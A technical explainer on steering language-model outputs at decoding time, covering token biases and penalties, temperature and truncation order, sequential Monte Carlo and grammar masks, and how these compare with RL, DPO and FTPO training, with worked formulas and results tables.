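In the results for goals, with the mask alone and 50 candidates, importance sampling scored 0.069 and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.595. Both methods approach the same global product as the number of candidates grows, so at least one of them must still have been far from it with only 50.

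McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of hand-written rules in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They wanted small models to use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversations with English learners. They wrote a short Python program for each of five constructions. While the model writes, the program applies a penalty that shrinks once a cue such as "enjoy" appears. When the sentence is complete, the program parses it and rejects it if the construction is missing.

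With detailed prompts, a model with half a billion parameters used the right construction in 58% of its responses with one candidate and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times as large. The candidates were sampled from the language model itself, with no local product, and the rules affected only the candidates' weights. This suits a rule that can be checked conclusively only on a finished sentence, a check that no fixed token score can make. A language model judged the responses, but human raters broadly agreed with it on a sample.

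### Drawing better candidates

Sequential Monte Carlo needs fewer candidates when its proposal, the distribution that supplies them, is closer to the global product. Dang and colleagues built two proposals to replace the usual grammar mask.

Their simpler proposal bans every token that cannot lead to a valid text within the length limit, which rules out the endless opening brackets. Their other proposal also estimates how likely the model is to finish with a valid text after each token. The estimates come from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, which Dang and colleagues trained on two million samples from the language model. The hidden Markov model can efficiently add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which gives an approximate expected future factor.

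When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to call functions in JSON format, about 95% of its outputs were valid under the ordinary mask, with either 4 or 16 candidates. Both new proposals produced only valid outputs. The ordinary mask reached 69.7% accuracy with 16 candidates, while the proposal with the largest hidden Markov model reached 70.5% with 4.

For SQL, the accuracies were as follows:

| Proposal | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | Slowdown |
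|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 1.08× |
| Mask with length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 1.10× |
| Mask with estimated future | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 3.1× to 10.2× |

The slowdowns are relative to unconstrained generation and come from the function-calling task. They suggest that the length limit is the better choice, because it adds almost no time and achieves nearly the same accuracy with eight candidates, whereas the estimated future makes each token several times slower. Generating four candidates at a tenth of the speed may take longer than generating sixteen at nearly full speed. Dang and colleagues tested only hard constraints, so these figures don't show how much a similar estimate would help with soft rules.

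### When the correction is worth its cost

Most of the extra computation comes from generating several texts to return one. With ten candidates, the model computes about ten times as many next-token distributions. A graphics processor can do much of this in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the amount of computation. In McCurdy and colleagues' tests, most models still produced more than 100 words a minute with 32 candidates, which is faster than language learners read (70 to 90 words a minute). Llama 3.1 8B produced only 60. Resampling takes hardly any time, and the slow checks in Loula and colleagues' experiments rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

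If a program must produce very many texts of the same kind, training the model may take less computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. The trained model then generates only one text per request. On two of three tasks, the trained models matched or beat importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text.

The correction is also unnecessary if the step normalisers hardly vary between texts. A penalty on the angle bracket leaves the normaliser close to one wherever the bracket was already unlikely, so a rule set with a few such penalties may need no correction. A user can check this by generating a few dozen texts with the local product and multiplying together each text's step normalisers. If the results are nearly equal across texts, the local and global products are probably close to each other, although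 a small sample can miss a rare text with a very large weight.

The correction helps most when a rule applies late in a text but an early token decides whether the text can satisfy it, as with the forced "Glasgow". It also requires factors that make sense when multiplied over a whole text. The scores in rules like those of Hewitt and colleagues are only meaningful for comparing tokens at the same step, so the local product is the right choice for them, and it also takes less compute.

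## Choosing how strong each rule is

A rule score changes a token's odds by the same factor at every step, but how far its probability moves depends on how likely the base model made it. Suppose the base model gives a token the probability $p$, the token's rule factor is $f$, and no other token has a score. Before rescaling, the token has $fp$ and all the others together still have $1-p$. Its new probability is therefore

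$$p' = \frac{fp}{1 - p + fp}$$

| Base probability | Score -4 | Score -1 | Score +1 | Score +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.9998 |

A score of -4 lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.02, but from 0.99 only to about 0.64. A score of +4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.98, but from 0.001 only to 0.05.

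The formula becomes a simple addition if we replace each probability with its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + r$$

Solving this for $r$ gives the score needed to move a base probability to a chosen target. Lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.01 takes a score of -4.6, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 takes -9.2.

A score of -4 lowers a token's probability most when its base probability is 0.88, which it cuts to 0.12. A score of -1 would cut it only to 0.73. Real models do assign probabilities this high. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied the word "wait" in the reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes before its answers. In the 100 responses that used the word most, its average probability was 0.88 at the places where it appeared. The average covers only places where the program picked "wait", so it overstates how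 likely the word is elsewhere.

With sampling, the length of the response matters too. A word with a probability of 0.001 at each step appears in about 18% of 200-token responses. A score of -4 reduces that to 0.4%.

### Temperature and truncation

Most programs let the user set a temperature as well as rules, and a rule's strength depends on which is applied first. If the program adds the rule's score $r$ to the logit and then divides by the temperature $T$, the score counts as $r/T$. A score of -4 then acts like -8 at a temperature of 0.5 and like -2 at a temperature of 2. If the program divides first, the temperature changes the differences between the logits but not the score.

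Suppose a token with a base probability of 0.9 has only one competitor and a score of -4:

| Temperature | No rule | Score added before dividing | Score added after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Implementations differ in whether they apply token biases and penalties before or after the temperature. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies them before. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, gives formulas that divide by the temperature before subtracting two common penalties. Anyone copying a score from one program to another should first check which order each one uses.

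Truncation methods such as top-p raise the same question. In the earlier five-token example, the base model gave the left angle bracket 0.50, "I" 0.20, "The" 0.15, "Sure" 0.10 and the EOS token 0.05, and the rules penalised the bracket and "I". If the program applies the rules first, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "The", "Sure" and the EOS token, so the two penalised tokens can't be sampled at all. If it truncates first, it drops the EOS token and keeps both penalised tokens.

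Truncating before applying the rules can disable a rule. If a token has a base probability of 0.99, a top-p of 0.9 leaves it as the only candidate, and no finite penalty can then change the outcome. An EOS rule would usually fail too, because truncation would discard an EOS token with a base probability of 0.0001 before the rule could raise that probability.

vLLM truncates after both the rules and the temperature. The manual page for llama.cpp's server, Debian's *llama-server*, lists penalties first, then truncation, and temperature last. *Sampling parameters*, from the documentation of the program mistral.rs, gives an order in which temperature and truncation both come before the penalties.

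A user can also change the strength of all the rules at once by raising the rule distribution to a power $\lambda$ before multiplying. This turns each factor $e^r$ into $e^{\lambda r}$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ halves every score. The rules keep their relative strengths, and the user has one number to tune instead of many.

### A word the rule only partly covers

Even the strongest score can't remove a word if the rule misses some of its tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a total probability of 0.70, of which 0.60 belongs to the token with a leading space and 0.10 to a capitalised version. Banning only the first token raises the second to 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, which is the lowest the word's probability can go under this rule.

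In its guide to setting biases, OpenAI shows how to discourage the word "time" by giving the lowest possible bias to its tokens with and without a leading space. It warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. Penalising those smaller tokens would also make other words that contain them less likely.

### Biases and penalties as rule factors

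Many programs already offer simple rules as settings. Three of them add a number to the logit, so each has an exact rule factor:

| Setting | Rule score | Rule factor |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token bias $b$ | $b$ at every step | $e^{b}$ |
| Presence penalty $\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ once the token has appeared | $e^{-\alpha}$ |
| Frequency penalty $\beta$ | $-\beta$ for each time it has appeared | $e^{-\beta c}$ after $c$ uses |

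OpenAI accepts biases from -100, which acts as a ban, to 100, which forces the token. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* recommends setting the two penalties to about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat, which gives factors from 0.90 down to 0.37. Values up to 2 (a factor of 0.14) suppress repetition strongly but can noticeably lower the quality of the text. The three-rule adapter's repetition rule is a presence penalty of 1.5, near the strong end of this range.

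A frequency penalty grows each time a token appears. At a setting of 0.5, a token that has appeared ten times has a score of -5, and one that has appeared 100 times has -50. A setting that works for a paragraph can therefore ruin an essay by practically banning "the" and the comma.

### The repetition penalty has no fixed factor

Keskar, McCann and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in *CTRL* (2019) to get the most reliable answers from greedy decoding without its repetitive loops. The penalty divides the logit of every token already used by a number $\theta$, instead of subtracting from it. They recommend a $\theta$ of about 1.2.

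The resulting rule score depends on the logit. Dividing 10 by 1.2 gives 8.33, a score of -1.67, while dividing 20 gives 16.67, a score of -3.33. For a negative logit, division has the wrong effect, because it moves -10 up to -8.33 and makes the used token more likely. Programs now usually multiply negative logits by $\theta$ instead:

| Logit | Factor, dividing always | Factor, multiplying negative logits |
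|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| -2 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| -10 | 5.29 | 0.14 |

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) analyses a deeper problem that this repair leaves unsolved. The penalty depends on the position of zero, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability. Suppose a used token has a logit of 2 and its only competitor, which is unused, has a logit of 1. The used token then has a probability of 73%, and a penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 63%. If 10 is added to both logits, the probability before the penalty is still 73%, but the same penalty lowers it to 15%. If 10 is subtracted from the original logits instead, the penalty lowers it to 20%.

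Hollows ran five models twice with this penalty at 1.3, once with 5 added to all logits and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs. With a presence penalty, the two runs gave identical texts. The percentages mostly reflect how early the texts diverged, since they differ almost everywhere after that point. On four of the models, the median first difference came between the 4th and 10th tokens.

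The position of zero on the logit scale also varies between real models. The median logit of the most probable token was 13.3 in GPT-2 large and 24.8 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If that token has already appeared, a repetition penalty of 1.3 has the same effect as a score of about -3.1 in the first model and -5.7 in the second.

A score of -5.7 is enough to break text that has to repeat itself, such as JSON, which needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. When Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real-world specifications, 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1 and 23% with a penalty of 1.3. In llama.cpp, penalising only the last 64 tokens (its default) gave a worse result, with 12% valid.

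Hollows also tested a version that converts the logits to log-probabilities before multiplying by $\theta$. This turns a used token's probability $p$ into $p^\theta$ before rescaling, so the position of zero no longer matters. With $\theta$ at 1.3, a probability of 0.1 falls to 0.05, but 0.99 falls only to 0.987. JSON validity stayed at 97%. The small effect on high probabilities is a drawback in a loop, where the model gives each repeated token a high probability. On four of seven models, no value of $\theta$ up to 10 reduced repetition as much as the ordinary penalty does at 1.15.

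A presence penalty is more predictable. It also makes the commas that JSON requires less likely, but at a setting of 1 it changes a greedy choice only if an unused token was at least 37% as probable as the top token before the penalty.

### Tuning by hand

Hewitt and colleagues tuned their rules on 56 instructions. They wrote some themselves, such as "What is Samyang Buldak ramen?", and got the rest from GPT-4 in a single session by asking for progressively harder ones. The GPT-4 examples include a legal passage to translate into German and a research proposal on microplastics. Win rates on this set agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own impressions of the responses.

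This set is too small to measure fine differences. A win rate near 24% on 56 instructions has a standard error of almost six percentage points, compared with about 1.5 on the test set. Comparing two versions on the same instructions removes some of this noise, but choosing between -4 and -5 for one token would still be mostly guesswork, so the scores are best read as approximate. This doesn't cast doubt on the 24.4% test result, because the test instructions weren't used for tuning.

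### Searching over strength and duration

Wang, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2025) searched more systematically in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which studies models that write a long chain of thought before the final answer. They found that these models often abandon a promising approach too early, and that wrong answers contain more changes of approach than right ones. Their thought-switching penalty, TIP, subtracts $\alpha$ from the logits of words such as "alternatively", but only during the first $\beta$ tokens of each line of reasoning.

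They tried penalties of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 and durations from 300 to 700 tokens on 60 problems from the 2022 and 2023 editions of AIME, a US mathematics competition. The model was QwQ-32B-Preview. They print accuracies for all but the largest penalty:

| Penalty | 300 tokens | 400 tokens | 500 tokens | 600 tokens | 700 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.2% | 39.3% | 38.5% | 39.8% | 37.1% |
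| 5 | 37.0% | 37.1% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 10 | 39.0% | 37.1% | 39.1% | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| 20 | 39.4% | 38.4% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 38.3% |

Wang and colleagues chose the best setting, a penalty of 3 for 600 tokens. They conclude that a stronger penalty generally helps up to a point, but this trend is clear only in the column for 300 tokens. Fifteen of the 20 settings score between 38.0% and 39.8%. With 32 samples per problem, random sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to about one percentage point, so the search mainly rules out a weak, short penalty.

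The formula helps explain why the penalty's size matters so little. A score of -3 already lowers a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.02, so a score of -20 can't lower it much further. The difference would be large only at steps where the model assigns the penalized token a high probability, since -3 lowers 0.88 only to 0.27. In the final tests, Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If their program added the penalty before dividing by the temperature, as vLLM does, a score of -3 had the effect of -4.3.

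They then used the same two values for every test:

| Model and test | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Switching words without | Switching words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science questions | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
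| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

TIP raised accuracy in all five comparisons. But the largest gain, 5.8 points on AIME 2024, came where the number of switching words fell least, which is odd if fewer switches explain the improvement. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gain equals fewer than two problems. TIP probably helps a little, but by how much is uncertain. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

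Ding and colleagues tried the extreme setting, banning "wait", "but", "alternatively" and similar words throughout the response. On six mathematics benchmarks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0 with the ban and 43.9 without it, and the ban made its responses 31% shorter. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which favours any method that shortens them.

A rule's strength can also change with position, as in the EOS rule. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule for reasoning models, a linear boost to the token that ends the chain of thought.

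### Fitting scores to examples

With a collection of good responses, a program can compute the scores. Suppose we want one fixed score $r_w$ for each token $w$, chosen so that the adapted model gives the collection the highest possible probability. Let $y_t$ be the token at position $t$ and $x_t$ the text before it. The logarithm of that probability is

$$L = \sum_t \left[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x_t) + r_{y_t} - \log \sum_u p_{\text{base}}(u \mid x_t)\, e^{r_u}\right]$$

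To see how $L$ responds to one score, take the derivative with respect to $r_w$. The first term doesn't contain $r_w$. The second contributes 1 at every position where $w$ occurs. The third contributes, at every position,

$$-\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x_t)\, e^{r_w}}{\sum_u p_{\text{base}}(u \mid x_t)\, e^{r_u}} = -p(w \mid x_t)$$

which is minus the token's probability under the product. If $N_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the collection, the total is

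$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = N_w - \sum_t p(w \mid x_t)$$

This is the observed count of the token minus its expected count. The program starts with all scores at zero, raises the score of each token that occurs more often than expected, lowers the others, and repeats until the counts match. $L$ is concave, so any local maximum the program finds is also the global maximum.

Suppose the good responses contain 1,000 tokens, two of them angle brackets, while the expected count under the base model is about 40. The fitted score is about -3 if those 40 come from a steady probability of 0.04 at every step, but about -7.5 if they come from 40 steps at which the bracket has a probability of 0.99. The second score is much stronger because it has to offset the base model's high confidence at those steps.

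The same derivation works for a rule that applies a single strength to many tokens. For the repetition rule, the gradient is the number of reused tokens in the good responses minus the expected number under the adapted model. If we write the strength as a positive penalty, the gradient changes sign.

This fitting is a small form of training. It needs example responses and an optimisation procedure, and the resulting numbers are learned rather than written by hand, although the base model's weights stay the same. Cohen and colleagues' method also counts as training, because it learns a score for every token in the vocabulary.

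This training can overfit. Most of a 32,000-token vocabulary never occurs in 1,000 tokens of text, and the gradient for each missing token is always negative, so its score keeps falling towards a ban. The usual remedy is to subtract $\frac{k}{2}\sum_w r_w^2$ from $L$, which penalises scores far from zero. Each fitted score then equals the remaining difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by $k$. With $k=1$, a token that the base model expected 0.03 times and that never occurred gets a score of about -0.03, while the bracket with a steady probability of 0.04 still gets about -2.3.

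Another weakness is harder to remove. The program computes every expected count on text from good responses, which never contains the loops or runs of chat markers that the base model produces when it generates text. A person who reads the model's output sees these failures and can write rules against them.

### Moving to another model or tokenizer

A score set to correct one model's habits may be too strong or too weak for another model. TIP's two values improved three models, but Wang and colleagues tuned them only on QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other two gained less. Part of the reason may be that the penalty lasts 600 tokens. On AIME 2024, that is longer than the average interval between switching words for QwQ-32B-Preview (about 460 tokens) but shorter than the average for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (about 820).

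Hollows looked for a conversion between the ordinary repetition penalty and the version based on probabilities. To match an ordinary penalty of 1.1, the probability-based version needed a setting of 2.51 on one model and 6.63 on another, so each model needs its own calibration.

Changing the tokenizer can break a rule. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to a vocabulary of 256 bytes. Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on its repetition. Every common byte appears within a few steps, so a presence penalty lowers nearly all the plausible candidates by the same amount, and rescaling the probabilities cancels the change. An EOS rule that counts tokens would also take effect at the wrong text length. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word. A response that ended after 142 tokens would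 have about 107 words with an ordinary tokenizer, but about 27 if each token were a single byte.

When switching to a new model, carrying over the intended probability is safer than carrying over the score. A user can run the new model on a few dozen prompts, look up the token's base probability at the steps where it causes trouble, and solve the log-odds formula for a new score. By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities from before any rule or temperature is applied, so the user can leave the old rules on while measuring.

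## Rules at decoding time compared with training

One common form of reinforcement learning has a product of distributions as its goal, so a shared formula connects training with token rules.

### The product that training aims at

In reinforcement learning, every finished text $y$ gets a reward $r(y)$. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, using KL divergence as the measure of distance. If $\pi$ is the model in training, the objective is

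$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Dividing everything by $\beta$ doesn't change which $\pi$ is best, and it turns the objective into an expected score minus a KL divergence. For single tokens, the unique best choice was the product of the base distribution and the exponential of the scores. The same derivation works for whole texts:

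$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This is a global product in which $r(y)/\beta$ is the text's total rule score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the base model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Without the KL penalty, the best model would always write the text with the highest reward.

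Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that answers the request and 0 for any other, and the base model answers one time in 1,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for an answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the ideal trained model answers 96% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4, and the model answers less than 1% of the time.

A trained model still writes one token at a time, so to match this global product, its next-token distributions must include the expected future factors. In the earlier two-token example, a perfectly trained model would choose A less often because A usually leads to the penalised token, even though the reward has no term for A.

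Training can store in the weights the look-ahead that a token rule lacks. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as fitting the combined distribution directly, which moves the computation needed for inference into training. Sequential Monte Carlo targets the same distribution but repeats that computation for every input.

### Where the analogy stops

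The formula describes the best possible result, and real training only approximates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that popular algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. A token rule has no such error within a step, because the program computes each local product exactly, but it introduces error by not accounting for the tokens that come later.

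Korbak and colleagues recommend choosing the target distribution separately from the method of approximating it. Their example is a dialogue system that must never swear. The target gives every text with a curse word a probability of zero and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. Training can approximate this target, while discarding texts with curses and sampling again reproduces it exactly. A token ban also removes the curses, but instead of discarding a text that would have contained one, it makes the model continue that text differently.

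Rule scores and rewards are also not interchangeable. Training a model with the three-rule adapter's total score as the reward would push it towards very short responses, for the reasons given in the discussion of global products. A reward can depend on anything a person or program can judge in a finished text, such as whether code passes its tests, but fixed token scores usually cannot express such judgements.

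Instruction tuning doesn't fit the formula in the same way, because it has no reward. It brings the model closer to the distribution of its training examples, regardless of how probable they were under the base model.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

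For two responses to the same prompt, the last term is the same, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Developers can therefore train on pairs without ever computing a reward or the normaliser. If $y_w$ is the better response in a pair, $y_l$ the worse one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_l)}\right)$$

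The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the better response becomes less likely, as long as the worse response's probability falls even more. The loss also never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two apart after the model prefers the better response. Both properties matter when the aim is a small, precise change, such as making a few overused phrases rarer.

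### The trouble with "catatonic"

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared token bans with training as ways to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models use far more often than people do. For example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, as in human text.

A token ban works badly on anything longer than one token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Their token ban acts on the first token of a banned word or phrase, so banning "catatonic" also removes every other word that starts with the token "cat". Similarly, a ban on "voice barely above a whisper" would remove "voice".

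A program could instead wait for "cat" and then ban only "atonic". This spares the other words but leaves the model stuck with a beginning it would rarely have chosen for them. Suppose that after "The patient was", the base model gives "cat" a probability of 10% and then continues with "atonic" 95% of the time:

| Method | "catatonic" | Another word starting with "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.5% | 0.5% |
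| Ban on "cat" | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on "atonic" after "cat" | 0 | 10% |
| Going back and choosing again | 0 | 0.5% |
| Global product | 0 | 0.55% |

Banning the second token makes the other words 20 times as common as they should be. Going back to the first token and drawing again comes very close to the global product. The sampler built by Paech and colleagues does this. When the model completes a banned phrase, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again.

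The sampler multiplies the probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a rule score of about $-23s$, applied only where a banned phrase has started. A strength of 0.2 gives a score of -4.6. After rescaling, the sampler discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one.

This leaves room for exceptions. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate only 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as likely as the next candidate, so the word stays and the program stops flagging it at that position. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

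The sampler can also catch sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y" because it searches the finished text. Fixed token scores could not do this, since every token in the pattern is an ordinary word.

### Training the ban into the weights

Backtracking takes time, so Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the banned phrases without the sampler's help. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses the sampler's corrections as training data. Each example contains the text up to a banned phrase, the phrase's first token as the rejected choice, and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

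The main part of the loss compares logits. Let $\Delta_c$ be the logit of alternative $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token, and let $m$ be the lead that the alternative should have:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \operatorname{clamp}\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}, 0, 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps each weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1. With the default lead of 2, an alternative whose logit is below the rejected token's gets the full weight of 1. One that leads by 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one that leads by 2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token, gets a weight of 0. Training therefore stops widening the gap between an alternative and the rejected token once it reaches 2, unlike in DPO.

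Two more terms limit how much the logits change. One penalises the squared change in the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives, but only beyond a small threshold. The other penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens. Paech and colleagues apply these penalties to logits rather than probabilities because lowering one token's probability necessarily raises others, and a penalty on probabilities would resist that.

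In one FTPO training run, the rejected tokens' logits fell by 3.9 on average and the alternatives' rose by 1.2, while other tokens' logits fell by 0.3. The drop of 3.9 is close to the score of -4 that Hewitt and colleagues gave the angle bracket by hand, but FTPO learns when to apply it. When Paech and colleagues practically disabled the required lead by raising it to 16, the model collapsed into repeating single words.

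### What each method cost in quality

Paech and colleagues gave gemma-3-12b lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases to avoid. In the printed settings, half of the shortest list is single words and the rest is two- or three-word sequences. The token ban used a bias of -100, and DPO used the same training pairs of tokens as FTPO. GPT-5 then graded 1,000 stories per method for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The unchanged model scored 67.8 out of 100.

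| Method | Phrases on the list | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | – | 0 | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The token ban did far worse than any of these, with a quality score of 28 at 8,000 phrases. Its stories were full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent sentences. The sampler removed every banned phrase and scored slightly above the unchanged model, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these slowdowns worst cases. Part of the delay comes from their program checking the text in chunks.

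FTPO stayed within 1% of the original quality or improved on it. The paper's text reports that DPO lost 6 to 15 points, but the scores in its table show a loss of 4.8 to 13.2. The difference between FTPO and DPO was larger on stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the unchanged model scored 51.3, FTPO between 47.5 and 52.3, and DPO between 26.9 and 36.6.

FTPO also had side effects. With the shortest list, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9%, although the list was unrelated to the test. Llama-3.3-70B became repetitive more easily under this training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and FTPO removed just 66% of the banned phrases.

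### How far to trust the comparison

Language models graded all the writing. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such judges, found that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Still, the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a fall from 68 to 28 accompanied by visible misspellings. Differences of one or two points are less reliable, so the safest reading is that FTPO and the sampler did about as well as the unchanged model.

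Paech and colleagues also invented the two winning methods and wrote the grading instructions. They did try DPO with a higher $\beta$ of 1.0 on a list of 1,000 phrases. This reduced its loss of quality to less than 1%, but it then removed only 75% of the phrases, against 94% for FTPO. They did not test token-level variants of DPO, several of which *TokenRatio* (2026) describes.

The experiment tested the token ban in a weaker form than any other method. The ban applied the strongest possible bias to the first token of every phrase on lists of thousands. The three-rule adapter scores only 15 tokens, mostly with moderate values, so the experiment provides little evidence about a short list like that. It does show that token bans scale badly, because each new phrase is likely to ban another common token.

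Telling a model not to use its favourite names can lead it to overuse new ones, a problem that overall quality scores can miss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how likely two randomly chosen characters were to share a name in about 45,000 stories written by 20 models. When the researchers told each model in the prompt not to use its 20 favourite names, the chance of a match fell from about 7% to under 2%, but most of the remaining matches came from new favourites, such as "Hemlock" in Gemma's stories. The share of English-language characters with names found in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

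The researchers saw the same shift in a Gemma model trained with FTPO, where names on the ban list became rare and other names replaced them. Token bans should have this effect too, because banning the most likely name makes the next most likely ones more common.

The program by Paech and colleagues can profile the model again after a first round of bans and add any patterns it now overuses to the list. But with the printed settings for the list of 2,000, the second round adds nothing.

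### Whether forcing a format lowers accuracy

A grammar mask that forces a model to write valid JSON is also a token rule, and many companies now use such masks to connect models to other software. Several researchers have asked whether these masks make models worse at reasoning.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated two possible causes of lower accuracy, the request for a format in the prompt and the mask that enforces the format. It tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table gives accuracy in free text and the average change, in percentage points, when the model had to use a format.

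| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | -5.8 | -8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | -6.6 | -8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | -0.9 | -2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | -3.5 | -6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | -3.4 | -4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | -4.9 | -4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | -5.2 | -8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | -15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
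| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues compared identical prompts with and without the mask on the first six models, which have downloadable weights. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Correcting the mask's distortion, for example with sequential Monte Carlo, can therefore address only the smaller part of the loss.

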